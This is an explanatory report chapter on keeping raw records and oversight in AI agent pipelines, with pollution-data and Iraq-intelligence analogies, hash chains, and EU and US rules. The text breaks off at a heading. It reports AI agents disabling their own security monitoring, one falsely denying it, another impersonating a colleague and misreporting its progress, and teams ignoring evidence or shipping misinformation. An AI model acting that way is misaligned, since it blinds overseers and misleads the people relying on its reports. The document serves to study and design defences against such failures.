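China's air pollution data provide the best evidence that automatic records can correct filtered reports. According to *Strategic capture* (2025), China has judged its city leaders partly on national environmental targets since 2005, while city governments controlled the collection of the pollution data. Many people suspected the cities of manipulating the figures. In 2014, the central government began automating the monitors.

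Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured how reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, changed when monitoring was automated. They used news reports to find the exact date of the change in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

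Their method, regression discontinuity, compares readings from just before and just after the change. In simplified form,

reading = *f*(*t*) + *τA* + weather + noise,

where *t* is the number of days since automation, *f* is a smooth curve, and *A* is 0 before automation and 1 after it. Traffic and industry usually change gradually, so *f* absorbs them. The remaining jump, *τ*, is the effect of the new monitoring. The researchers estimated it separately for all 654 stations.

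Reported PM10 rose at once by 35%, an average of 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter, and stayed higher. The old figures had therefore shown only about 74% of the pollution that the automatic monitors recorded. More than 70% of cities had an estimated rise, and it was statistically significant in 33, compared with about three expected by chance. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) found that underreporting was larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones.

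The jump could be misleading if the air had actually become dirtier on the day of the change. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, checked for this using a measure of haze that does not come from the ground monitors. They found no jump in the full sample and only a negligible one in part of it. The main result also held with other weather data and statistical specifications. A new instrument might read higher than an old one for technical reasons, but this would not easily explain why the gap was larger in poorer cities.

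The false figures had also misled residents. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Such searches strongly predict purchases, so people had probably been buying too little protection. Publicity about the new monitors may explain some of the increase.

### Tampering at the monitor

Automation protects a reading after the instrument takes it, but officials can still interfere with the air the instrument samples. In March 2017, Zhang Wenqing, head of the environmental protection bureau in the city of Linfen, asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. According to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*, the people who did the tampering were to get 3,000 yuan (about $460) a month. They also received masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities.

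China Daily reports that the national monitoring center eventually noticed abnormal data from Linfen, and inspectors found that someone had tampered with six stations. A court sent five people, including Zhang, to prison and 11 more to a house of detention. The central government had moved control of data collection from cities to outside operators in 2016, but this did not prevent the tampering. The center caught it because it had access to the raw data.

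Caixin Global's *What bad air* (2018) describes cruder methods, such as environmental workers stuffing cotton padding into monitors and mist cannons spraying near a monitoring site in Hunan province twice in one day. A monitor surrounded by mist accurately measures the air around it, but that air is no longer typical of the city.

Cities can get a similar result legally by cleaning up around the monitors first. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* used satellite data to show that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that 121 official documents from 72 cities openly listed measures for the areas around monitors, such as traffic restrictions. The chance of observing industrial activity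 within three kilometers of a monitor fell by 10.1%.

People who live near the monitors breathe cleaner air, but the readings become a worse guide to the rest of the city. *Selective siting or strategic cleaning* found the same pattern, but no evidence that officials had put the monitors in clean places to begin with, largely because the central authorities chose most of the sites. Likewise, a general who checks only whether engines start should expect vehicles with charged batteries and worn brakes. Choosing what to measure and where without the workshop's advice would help, as would changing some of the measurements from time to time.

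### Unvetted intelligence before the Iraq war

Direct access to raw data also bypasses people who would have caught mistakes in it. In 2002, officials at the US Defense Department went through intelligence reports themselves to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, gave the job to his special assistant and two Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analysts on loan to the policy office of Douglas Feith, an under secretary.

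They had some reason to distrust the usual channel. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) gives the office's account. One of the analysts had found a 1998 CIA report that mentioned that Osama bin Laden had requested and received training from an Iraqi service. She obtained the reports behind it and urged the DIA to circulate them. A senior analyst replied that the information was old, and that publishing it "would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". If this account is accurate, the middle layer was holding back information partly because of who might use it.

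On July 25, 2002, the same analyst wrote a 26-point memo titled "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case". The staff turned this work into a briefing, which they gave to Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld on August 8. Six days later, a senior DIA analyst went through all 26 points and disagreed with more than half.

Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting inspector general, described what happened next at a February 2007 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). On August 15, the policy staff briefed George Tenet, the director of central intelligence. Tenet called the briefing "useful", but later told Gimble's office that he had disagreed with it and had been trying to end the meeting politely. He arranged for analysts from both sides to meet on August 20. The CIA made minor changes to its own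 report and offered to add the policy staff's disagreements as footnotes, but the staff did not think it was their place to do this.

In September, the staff gave their briefing to the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff without mentioning the objections. This version included a slide about "fundamental problems" in how the intelligence agencies assessed the information. The staff had removed that slide before they briefed Tenet, who could have responded to it.

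The briefing described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. *Levin Releases Newly Declassified Pentagon Inspector General Report on Intelligence Assessment Activities* (2007), from Senator Carl Levin's office, reports that both the CIA and the DIA disavowed this description. The briefing also listed a Prague meeting between the lead hijacker and an Iraqi intelligence officer as a "known contact". The agencies thought nobody could verify that meeting, and Gimble told the senators that later evidence had proved it never took place.

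Gimble's office interviewed 72 people and found that the work was legal and that Defense Department leaders had authorized it. It still called the work "inappropriate", because the briefings did not clearly show that they differed from the agencies' consensus. Gimble argued that anyone who presents unvetted information despite a known disagreement should present both sides. He did not judge which side was right about Iraq.

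The policy office rejected the finding. It argued that the staff had written a critique for their superiors, not an intelligence assessment, and had marked every version as a draft. It also said that the people they briefed already had the agencies' own assessments, and that requiring staff to set out the consensus every time would discourage hard questions. The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal* reports that Feith called the finding "bizarre". *IG Report* (Miles, 2007) quotes a Pentagon spokesman who cited an earlier Senate review, in which some analysts said that policymakers' questions had led them to information they had overlooked.

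The critique therefore did some good. But even if the White House officials knew the CIA was generally skeptical, they may not have known that a DIA analyst had just rejected more than half of the points behind the briefing. Gimble's office did not interview the deputy national security adviser, so it could not show what he knew.

A large collection of raw reports can support almost any conclusion. Suppose that 3% of 2,000 reports wrongly suggest a link between two groups. Someone who collects only those will have 60 reports, which looks like a strong case. An analyst who knows the sources might discard most of the 60, but someone who bypasses that analyst will not learn why. Leaders should see the raw record together with comments from the people who normally vet it. In the truck example, a mechanic could explain that 12 failed starts at six in the morning came from testing a single starter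 motor.

### What a trace has to contain

Traces and telemetry are the raw data of an agent pipeline. In the truck example, the officer could trace the figure of 131 back to last year's file only if the third subagent's trace included:

- the orchestrator's exact instructions
- every tool call, with the name of the file the subagent tried to open
- every result word for word, including the error message
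- the date of the file that it read instead
- the time of each step, and the versions of the model and the software running it
- an identifier that connects this trace to the orchestrator's run.

The storage system's telemetry should list each attempt to open a file, and whether it worked, separately from the trace. If the telemetry lists a failed read that does not appear in the trace, an entry was lost or changed.

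A trace may also include the agent's written reasoning, which can help explain an action. But the agent wrote it, so it is closer to testimony than to a measurement, and the agent can shape it more easily than it can shape records of what it did. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring.

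The software that runs the agents needs its own log. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the traces of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four other agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. People who had labeled these 25 failures earlier blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of them, though a simple text search for the crash was enough to find the real cause.

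Common tools record much of what a trace needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors as typical contents. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, records each operation as a "span", with its start and end times and the identifier of the operation that called it. But its conventions for language models have treated message text as optional. A builder who keeps the default settings may therefore know that a subagent finished in nine seconds, but not what it reported.

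### Agents that can change the record

An agent that can edit its own log or switch off its monitor has a power that no inspector would give the workshop chief. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases that OpenAI found in October 2026. On October 3, an agent doing a repair disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

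OpenAI discovered the second case on October 6. An agent moving a program to a new setup had removed the program's monitoring to make the code match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company suggested that the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

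The user could check the agent's denial without an explanation of its motives, by comparing the code from before and after the job to see whether the monitor was still there. Asking the agent again would be a much weaker check, because the second answer would come from the same source.

An agent can also be wrong without denying anything. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the next 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. Each report may have matched what the agent had inferred, and only the log showed that Turner never got the message.

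The surrounding system should therefore write the log, under an account the agents cannot use. Agents that repair or move software need particular care, since the monitoring code may be part of what they are editing. In the first OpenAI case, the lack of alerts would have looked like good news to the security team. If the monitor sends a short signal every minute, the team can be warned when the signal stops. The officer should also be able to open the log directly, because an orchestrator that fetches it could return a shortened version.

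### How a hash chain reveals edits

People who run the system can usually still change the log, and a hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing a single character gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, the system computes the code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry and *H* is the hash function. The codes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones, which usually have 64 characters. Someone has changed the second entry to "Read 50 records".

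| Original log entry | Original code | Correct code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tried to open this year's file for depot 3 | 4f2a | 4f2a |
| 2. Error: could not read file | 91c7 | 3b88 |
| 3. Opened last year's file: 46 of 50 ready | d05e | 6e14 |

If the editor changes only the text, a checker who recomputes the codes will get 3b88 for the second entry instead of the stored 91c7. If the editor also replaces that code, the third entry no longer matches. If the editor recomputes every code, the chain is consistent but ends in 6e14 instead of d05e.

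To catch this, someone outside the editor's control must have a copy of the last code. The system could send it to another team every minute and at the end of each run. The copy would also reveal whether someone had deleted the last entry, which is otherwise undetectable because the shorter chain is still valid. Edits made before the code is sent will still go unnoticed.

A hash chain shows that somebody changed the log, but it does not recover the original text, so the system also needs a backup. It also cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, so a misleading reading from a monitor inside a cloud of mist would pass every check.

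### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. This requirement has been postponed and now starts on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and let the organizations that use it monitor its operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each run of the model with a unique identifier. Organizations that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*,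 a company guide.

Article 12 covers the collection of logs better than their protection. It does not require hash chains or forbid an agent to edit its own logs, so a company could meet its wording with records that are easy to alter. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so an army's truck pipeline would need separate rules.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a log might show that the system sent an officer a warning, but not whether the officer opened it or whose job it was to respond.

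### Evidence that nobody used

Agents often fail to use evidence they already have. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (April 2026) describes a simulated service company called Helios. Five agents, in roles such as finance and engineering, had to deal with an outage at an important customer. If the outage lasted past a certain point, the company owed the customer a credit and had to review the case.

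The finance agent wrote about "release timing" but did not mention the decision to hold an approval, which was part of the cause. The engineering agent worked from that line and left out the hold entirely. The operations agent then changed the work order's status to "monitoring". In round five, all five agents received the decisive evidence. They wrote five more reports but did not correct the official record, in which the outage clock had stopped too early. A single agent given the same scenario did not make this mistake.

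The simulation shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. The author had tried several other scenarios in which the agents behaved well, and kept changing the setup until the problem appeared. In one of those earlier scenarios, every agent could see the same lasting memo, and they behaved like a group editing a single note, which made the test too easy. A shared record may therefore prevent some of this drift, although the author did not test it as a remedy.

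Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, with a separate instance of Claude reading each trace in full. In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually it was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

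Contradicting evidence was present in 90% of the 29 Magentic-One runs and 64% of the 59 runs of another system, CaptainAgent. Magentic-One's orchestrator was fairly good at detecting that it was stuck in a loop, but its new plan usually rested on the same mistaken belief, so it soon got stuck again in a slightly different way. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all 95 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or state.

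These figures do not show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contained only failures and excluded runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and corrected itself in time. A language model labeled the failures, and the researchers did not measure how well its labels agreed with those of a human using the same instructions. Still, the evidence was available in most of these failures, so more access alone would not have prevented them.

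Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the failed runs. They did not rerun the tasks with such a reader, so they did not measure how many failures it would prevent. Access to the originals also does not guarantee that a reader will catch problems, since the second-tier chairs in RI-Bench had all the reviews and still almost always agreed with the first tier.

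### Who reads the log

A person can read only a small part of what agents record. The log of the agent that renamed its account has 201 events from 22 minutes of work. If 300 subagents each produce 200 events, the officer has 60,000 events to read, which would take 83 hours at five seconds each. Wang and colleagues excluded traces longer than 200,000 characters, on the grounds that neither a person nor a model reads those in one pass.

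Another model can read the logs when there are too many for any group of people to read. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system in which one model reviews tens of millions of interactions by OpenAI's internal coding agents. But a model that summarizes the log for the officer adds a new layer between them, and it can leave out the same caveat that the orchestrator left out.

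A fixed rule can check the whole log without summarizing it, for example by searching for failed reads that the report omits. It produces false alarms because agents often hit an error and then fix it. A model could help sort the alarms if it had to quote the log entry showing that each error was fixed.

Every claim in a summary should also link to the entries that support it, so that the officer can check a few claims at random. If three of 30 claims are wrong, checking five claims finds at least one wrong claim 43% of the time, and checking ten does so 72% of the time. These checks will not reveal what the summary left out. To find that, the officer has to pick some errors at random from the log and see whether the summary mentions them.

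OpenAI's developer guidance, *Misalignment monitoring*, recommends that developers not automatically retry blocked work after an alert. They should first preserve the tool calls and application records, then have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The guidance also warns that an action may already be complete by the time the monitor notices it, and that stopping the agent does not undo it.

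## Fitting the remedies into one military agent pipeline

All of these remedies take time, and a headquarters has little of it before a briefing. To see how the remedies might fit together, suppose the army extends the truck pipeline from three depots to 200 workshops. Every night, 200 subagents each read one workshop's maintenance files and write a short readiness report. An orchestrator combines the reports into a one-page summary by 5:00. A staff officer starts work at 6:00 and briefs the commander at 7:00. On an average day, eight of the 200 reports hide a failure, such as a file the subagent could not open.

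The officer has one hour, and two inspectors, who answer to a different headquarters, have the rest of the day. One of the inspectors starts at 5:00. The times in the table are assumptions chosen to show how quickly the officer's hour fills up.

| Remedy | What it reads | Who hears from it | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent field | What each subagent could not read or confirm | Staff officer | 20 minutes a day, for ten notes |
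| Monitor agent, with a fixed rule that searches for failed reads | All traces and the storage system's telemetry | Early inspector, who passes confirmed problems to the officer | 45 minutes a day for the inspector, 10 for the officer |
| Devil's advocate agent | The summary and the traces behind it | Staff officer, who also gets the orchestrator's answers | 15 minutes a day, for three objections |
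| Links from the summary to the logs | The entries behind five figures | Staff officer | 10 minutes a day |
| Skip-level call | Nothing, since the commander asks a mechanic | Commander | 10 minutes a day |
| Random log check | 20 reports and their traces | The inspectors' headquarters | 200 minutes a day |
| Planted faults | The summary, compared with a sealed list | Commander | 2 hours a week for a red team |
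| Truck inspection | The trucks | The inspectors' headquarters | 4 hours a week |

The officer's share takes 55 minutes, which leaves five to prepare the briefing. If a storage fault blocked 60 files in one night, the dissent notes alone would take two hours, so the system should group notes that have the same cause and show the officer each group as one line with a count.

Only the phone call and the truck inspection can reveal a false entry in the maintenance files. If a workshop chief records a broken truck as working, the subagent will still read the file correctly, the trace will show no error, and every monitor will pass the report.

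The plan also assumes that the army controls every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this singular governance and warns that an organization loses some control when its agents work with other organizations' agents. If a contractor repairs the trucks and its agents write the reports, the army can't rewrite those agents' instructions and may not see their traces. It would have to secure that access in the contract.

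### Checking 20 reports out of 200

The random log check finds a problem only if a hidden failure happens to be in the sample. When the inspectors check 20 of the 200 reports, the chance that one particular failure escapes is 180/200. If it does, the next one escapes with a chance of 179/199, and so on. The chance that all eight escape is

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (173/193) ≈ 0.42.

The inspectors therefore find at least one hidden failure about 58% of the time. The table shows how this changes with sample size, at ten minutes per report.

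| Reports checked | Chance of finding at least one failure | Average number found, out of 8 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 0.4 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 20 | 58% | 0.8 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 40 | 84% | 1.6 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 60 | 95% | 2.4 | 10 hours |

Even with 60 checks, more than five of the eight failures usually reach the commander unnoticed. Random checks are much better at showing that the chain loses bad news than at finding all of it. If there are eight new hidden failures each day, checking 20 reports a day has a 99% chance of finding at least one in a five-day week. Random checks therefore suit inspectors who finish hours after the briefing, when they can still fix the pipeline but not that morning's summary.

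These figures hold only if an inspector who opens the right trace always recognizes the failure. If the inspector misses one failure in five, the chance of finding a failure in a day's 20 reports drops from 58% to 49%.

Choosing which reports to check by risk helps a great deal if the builder knows where failures tend to occur. Suppose a simple rule marks 50 reports as risky because their files are old or the subagent had to retry a read, and six of the eight hidden failures are among them. Checking 20 of those 50 finds at least one failure 96% of the time. It finds 2.4 failures on average, the same as 60 random checks across all the reports.

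But this can never find the two failures outside the marked group, and the rule may be wrong. If only one of the eight is in the marked group, the chance falls to 40%, which is worse than choosing at random. A mixed sample is safer. With 15 reports from the marked group and five from the rest, the chance is still 90% if the rule works, and the five give the inspectors some chance of noticing if it stops working.

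### Teams that lose sight of a goal

So far, the number of hidden failures has been fixed at eight, but it also depends on how the builder divides responsibility among the agents. Two 2026 studies examined how such divisions affect what a team does.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams built on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that earned most from poor customers who kept refinancing their loans. In the other two, a team wrote software. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores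 on those jobs. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

Some of the teams' failures closely resemble filtered reporting. In the consultancy, agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no response, and the others then stopped writing to them. In one software run, the team was building a program to recommend news articles. One agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that moved likely misinformation to the top. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Anyone who read only the documentation would have thought the program worked as intended.

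Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents check their own work less, because each can assume another agent will do it.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and one of the software tasks, but did not shrink on the news task. The two GPT models mostly showed no such difference, though for GPT-4.1 this was because the single agents also scored badly.

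### Nine agents and a sepsis test

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, November 2026) tried to repair the teams in the two software tasks. Their study is the best available comparison of remedies because they changed only the remedy and kept the task, the model and the basic team the same.

The basic team had one project manager agent and eight coder agents, all running the same Claude model. The manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other.

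In the main task, the team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had 400 patient records to build the program from, and the researchers tested it on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

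No program could meet both goals. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, while a $1,000 budget pays to treat only 14 people. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up, and the researchers compared the teams' choices with those of a single agent doing the whole job. They ran each version about 30 times per model.

With Mythos Preview, the basic team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

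Several familiar remedies did not reliably close this gap:

- Reviewers had to approve each coder's work. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, and then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems.
- Every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program.
- Coders had to escalate any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do.

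The escalation that failed here stayed inside the team, and the manager was the middle layer. The result therefore does not show what would happen if coders could reach a person.

Other changes helped more. A designated safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. A safety specification was a document the manager wrote before dividing up the work, setting out what a safe program had to do. The table shows each version's gain over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

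| Change | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +54 | +16 | −3 | 0 | +6 |
| Safety specification | +54 | +16 | +7 | +5 | +11 |
| Safety lead | +79 | +23 | +38 | +16 | −1 |
| Safety lead and specification | +84 | +29 | +36 | +19 | +11 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +59 | +36 | +35 | +1 | +5 |

Only the lead and specification together reliably brought teams into the range of single-agent results. Even then, with Opus 4.7, teams scored about seven points below the single agent's average. With Mythos Preview, a group chat nearly closed the gap between teams and the single agent, but with Opus 4.6 it made no useful difference, so a builder can't assume a remedy will work as well with another model.

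To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In the basic teams, an agent noticed harm in only about 27% of runs, averaged over the five models. Agents that noticed harm sometimes left the problem to others or explained it away. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because other people could.

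Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for most of the single agent's advantage. Averaged over the models, its catch rate was 24 percentage points higher than the team's, but only four points higher after adjusting for those three behaviors. The safety lead's advantage similarly shrank from 26 points to six. The specification's advantage hardly changed, from 15 points to 14, so the specification probably worked by making the coders more cautious in their own parts. The researchers did not assign the three behaviors at random, so the adjustment is weaker evidence than the comparison between team designs.

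The safety score also has a serious weakness, since a program can catch every case by treating all 100 patients at $4,000 each. Almost a third of the sepsis runs got a perfect score. With Mythos Preview, teams with a lead and specification caught 25 percentage points more of the cases than the single agent, and some of that gain may come from expensive overtreatment.

Results on the news task were similar, but the differences were smaller. The team trailed the single agent by only three points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. A lead and specification brought the team to within a few points of the single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where the team stayed eight points behind. But diffusion of responsibility explained little of the gap. In further tests on consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of delegation was enough to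 raise an Opus 4.1 team's score above the single agent's.

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A builder therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from how the team did on a different task. All five were Claude models, so the results may differ for other companies' models.

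### A lead for the readiness report

In the readiness pipeline, one agent could be responsible for the accuracy of the summary, with authority to question any subagent and correct any count. Its written specification might have three rules. A truck counts as ready only if somebody has started it in the past week. If a subagent can't open the current file, it must report the trucks in that file as "unknown" and may not estimate. The summary must give the number of unknown trucks next to the number of ready ones.

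Under these rules, the report on the original three depots would change from "131 of 150 trucks are ready" to "85 trucks are ready, 15 are not, and 50 are unknown". The officer would then know to phone the third depot.

Nobody has tested such a lead on readiness reports. The sepsis teams had to choose between two goals, while a subagent that can't read a file only has to say so. The two situations are more alike if the instructions also stress that the commander wants a high number or a complete answer.

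The lead would also need less power than in the experiment, where it could change any file. It should not be able to edit the logs or the subagents' dissent fields. The person who reads the summary needs a way to check the lead, since a single responsible agent is a single point of failure.

### When remedies get in each other's way

A second reviewer can make the first one less careful. As with the two monitors described earlier, two reviewers who each catch 70% of hidden failures independently would together catch 91%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 45%, together they catch about 70%, no more than one careful reviewer would alone. If they also tend to miss the same failures, they would catch even fewer. Giving each reviewer a different job reduces this problem. In the pipeline, the monitor checks for failures missing from the reports, the advocate challenges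 the summary, and the inspectors check whether both did their work.

Bypass channels can leave the ordinary chain with less information. If a subagent's note about an unreadable file goes only to the staff officer, the orchestrator can't use it to correct a total, and the supply office that orders batteries from the orchestrator's summary will never see it. The system should send each note to both the staff officer and the orchestrator, and the summary should include the number of unresolved notes.

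Some fixes add words without adding information. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could send work back for revision up to twice, and another from a team whose manager could only comment.

The reports from teams that had to revise on demand were no longer than the others, but they contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Judge models rated them about a tenth of a point lower on a five-point scale for both usefulness and clarity. These teams also used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process. The product specifications in their reports were no more accurate, though both kinds of team already scored near the top on that measure. Their first drafts were about as good as the other teams' reports,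 so the revisions apparently made the reports worse.

Extra hedging in a readiness report hides the caveats that matter. An officer who has read "may" in 40 reports will probably overlook it in the forty-first, where a file really was unreadable. The orchestrator should send a report back only for a reason someone can check, such as a missing file date.

Alarms can also pile up faster than people can read them. Reid and colleagues (2026) include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine. In the pipeline, a single unreadable file could produce a dissent note and notices from the fixed rule, the monitor agent and the devil's advocate. The officer might mistake these for four problems, or for four independent confirmations, when all come from one error message. If notices rise from 20 to 80 and the officer still has time for only 20, three-quarters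 go unread. The system should merge notices that point to the same log entry and put those that affect today's decision first.

### What the US military requires

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is adopting agents quickly. In January 2026, it issued an AI strategy to its senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the strategy calls for an "AI-first warfighting force" and includes a 30-day "AI Model Parity requirement" meant to keep the department's models up to date. Under Enterprise Agents, one of the strategy's seven main projects, the department is writing what its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes as a playbook for building and deploying agents.

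By June, 1.6 million people had used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in its first six months, according to the CDAO (2026). Many of these agents are probably simple assistants, not pipelines. But if 100,000 agents each did one job a day and a monitor wrongly flagged 2% of the jobs, there would be 2,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 21 people working full time.

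Frequent model changes also limit how long a test result stays useful. Results from Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a newer model can behave quite differently in the same team, so if the army replaces the orchestrator's model every month, it has to repeat the planted-fault tests each time.

Guidance from the U.S. Army (2025) has the most specific rule on records among these documents. It requires the owners of AI systems to keep all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. The systems must also support "traceability, auditability" and compliance with records standards. The rule covers the Army's headquarters and commands, the National Guard and the Reserve.

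A subagent's report would clearly count as AI-generated content. An error message from a storage system is less clear, because no user typed it and no AI wrote it. It might fall under the broader duty to keep "records generated through AI systems", so a cautious builder would store it. Keeping official records does not by itself settle who controls them, including whether an agent can write to its own log.

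The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) is the main document on human responsibility. It requires AI systems for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and correct them when necessary. Under the memorandum, commanders at every level remain accountable for the lawful use of AI and for protecting civil liberties. It also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an orchestrator cannot be part of it. If the commander sends a convoy based on a wrong count, people remain responsible.

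But this definition treats monitoring only as an ability, and the memorandum does not require anyone to monitor at any particular time. It also does not mention logs or require a person to compare an AI summary with the underlying data. More detail may follow, since the memorandum orders a policy on governing AI in national security systems, standard methods for testing them, and a classified annex.

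The memorandum also ordered an update within 90 days to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A readiness pipeline is not a weapon, so the directive would not normally cover it, even though a false count could send soldiers into a fight without enough transport. The boundary is not always clear, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

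A rule that an agent may not edit its own logs would be safer in a law than in a department's guidance. GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "barrier removal" team that can waive requirements that slow AI adoption, unless they come from a statute. According to Courtney, Congress set binding requirements on AI cybersecurity, assessment teams and test environments in the defense act for fiscal year 2026.

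The department has also struggled to apply the rules it has. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, examined the department's AI projects in an October 2026 report. Officials told the watchdog that projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That office would not read the alarms from a truck pipeline itself, but someone has to check whether anyone reads them.

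The department's own inspectors have similar concerns. In July 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General opened an evaluation to follow up on earlier recommendations on AI policy, including some from a 2024 review of how the CDAO governs and buys AI.

### The strike on a school in Minab

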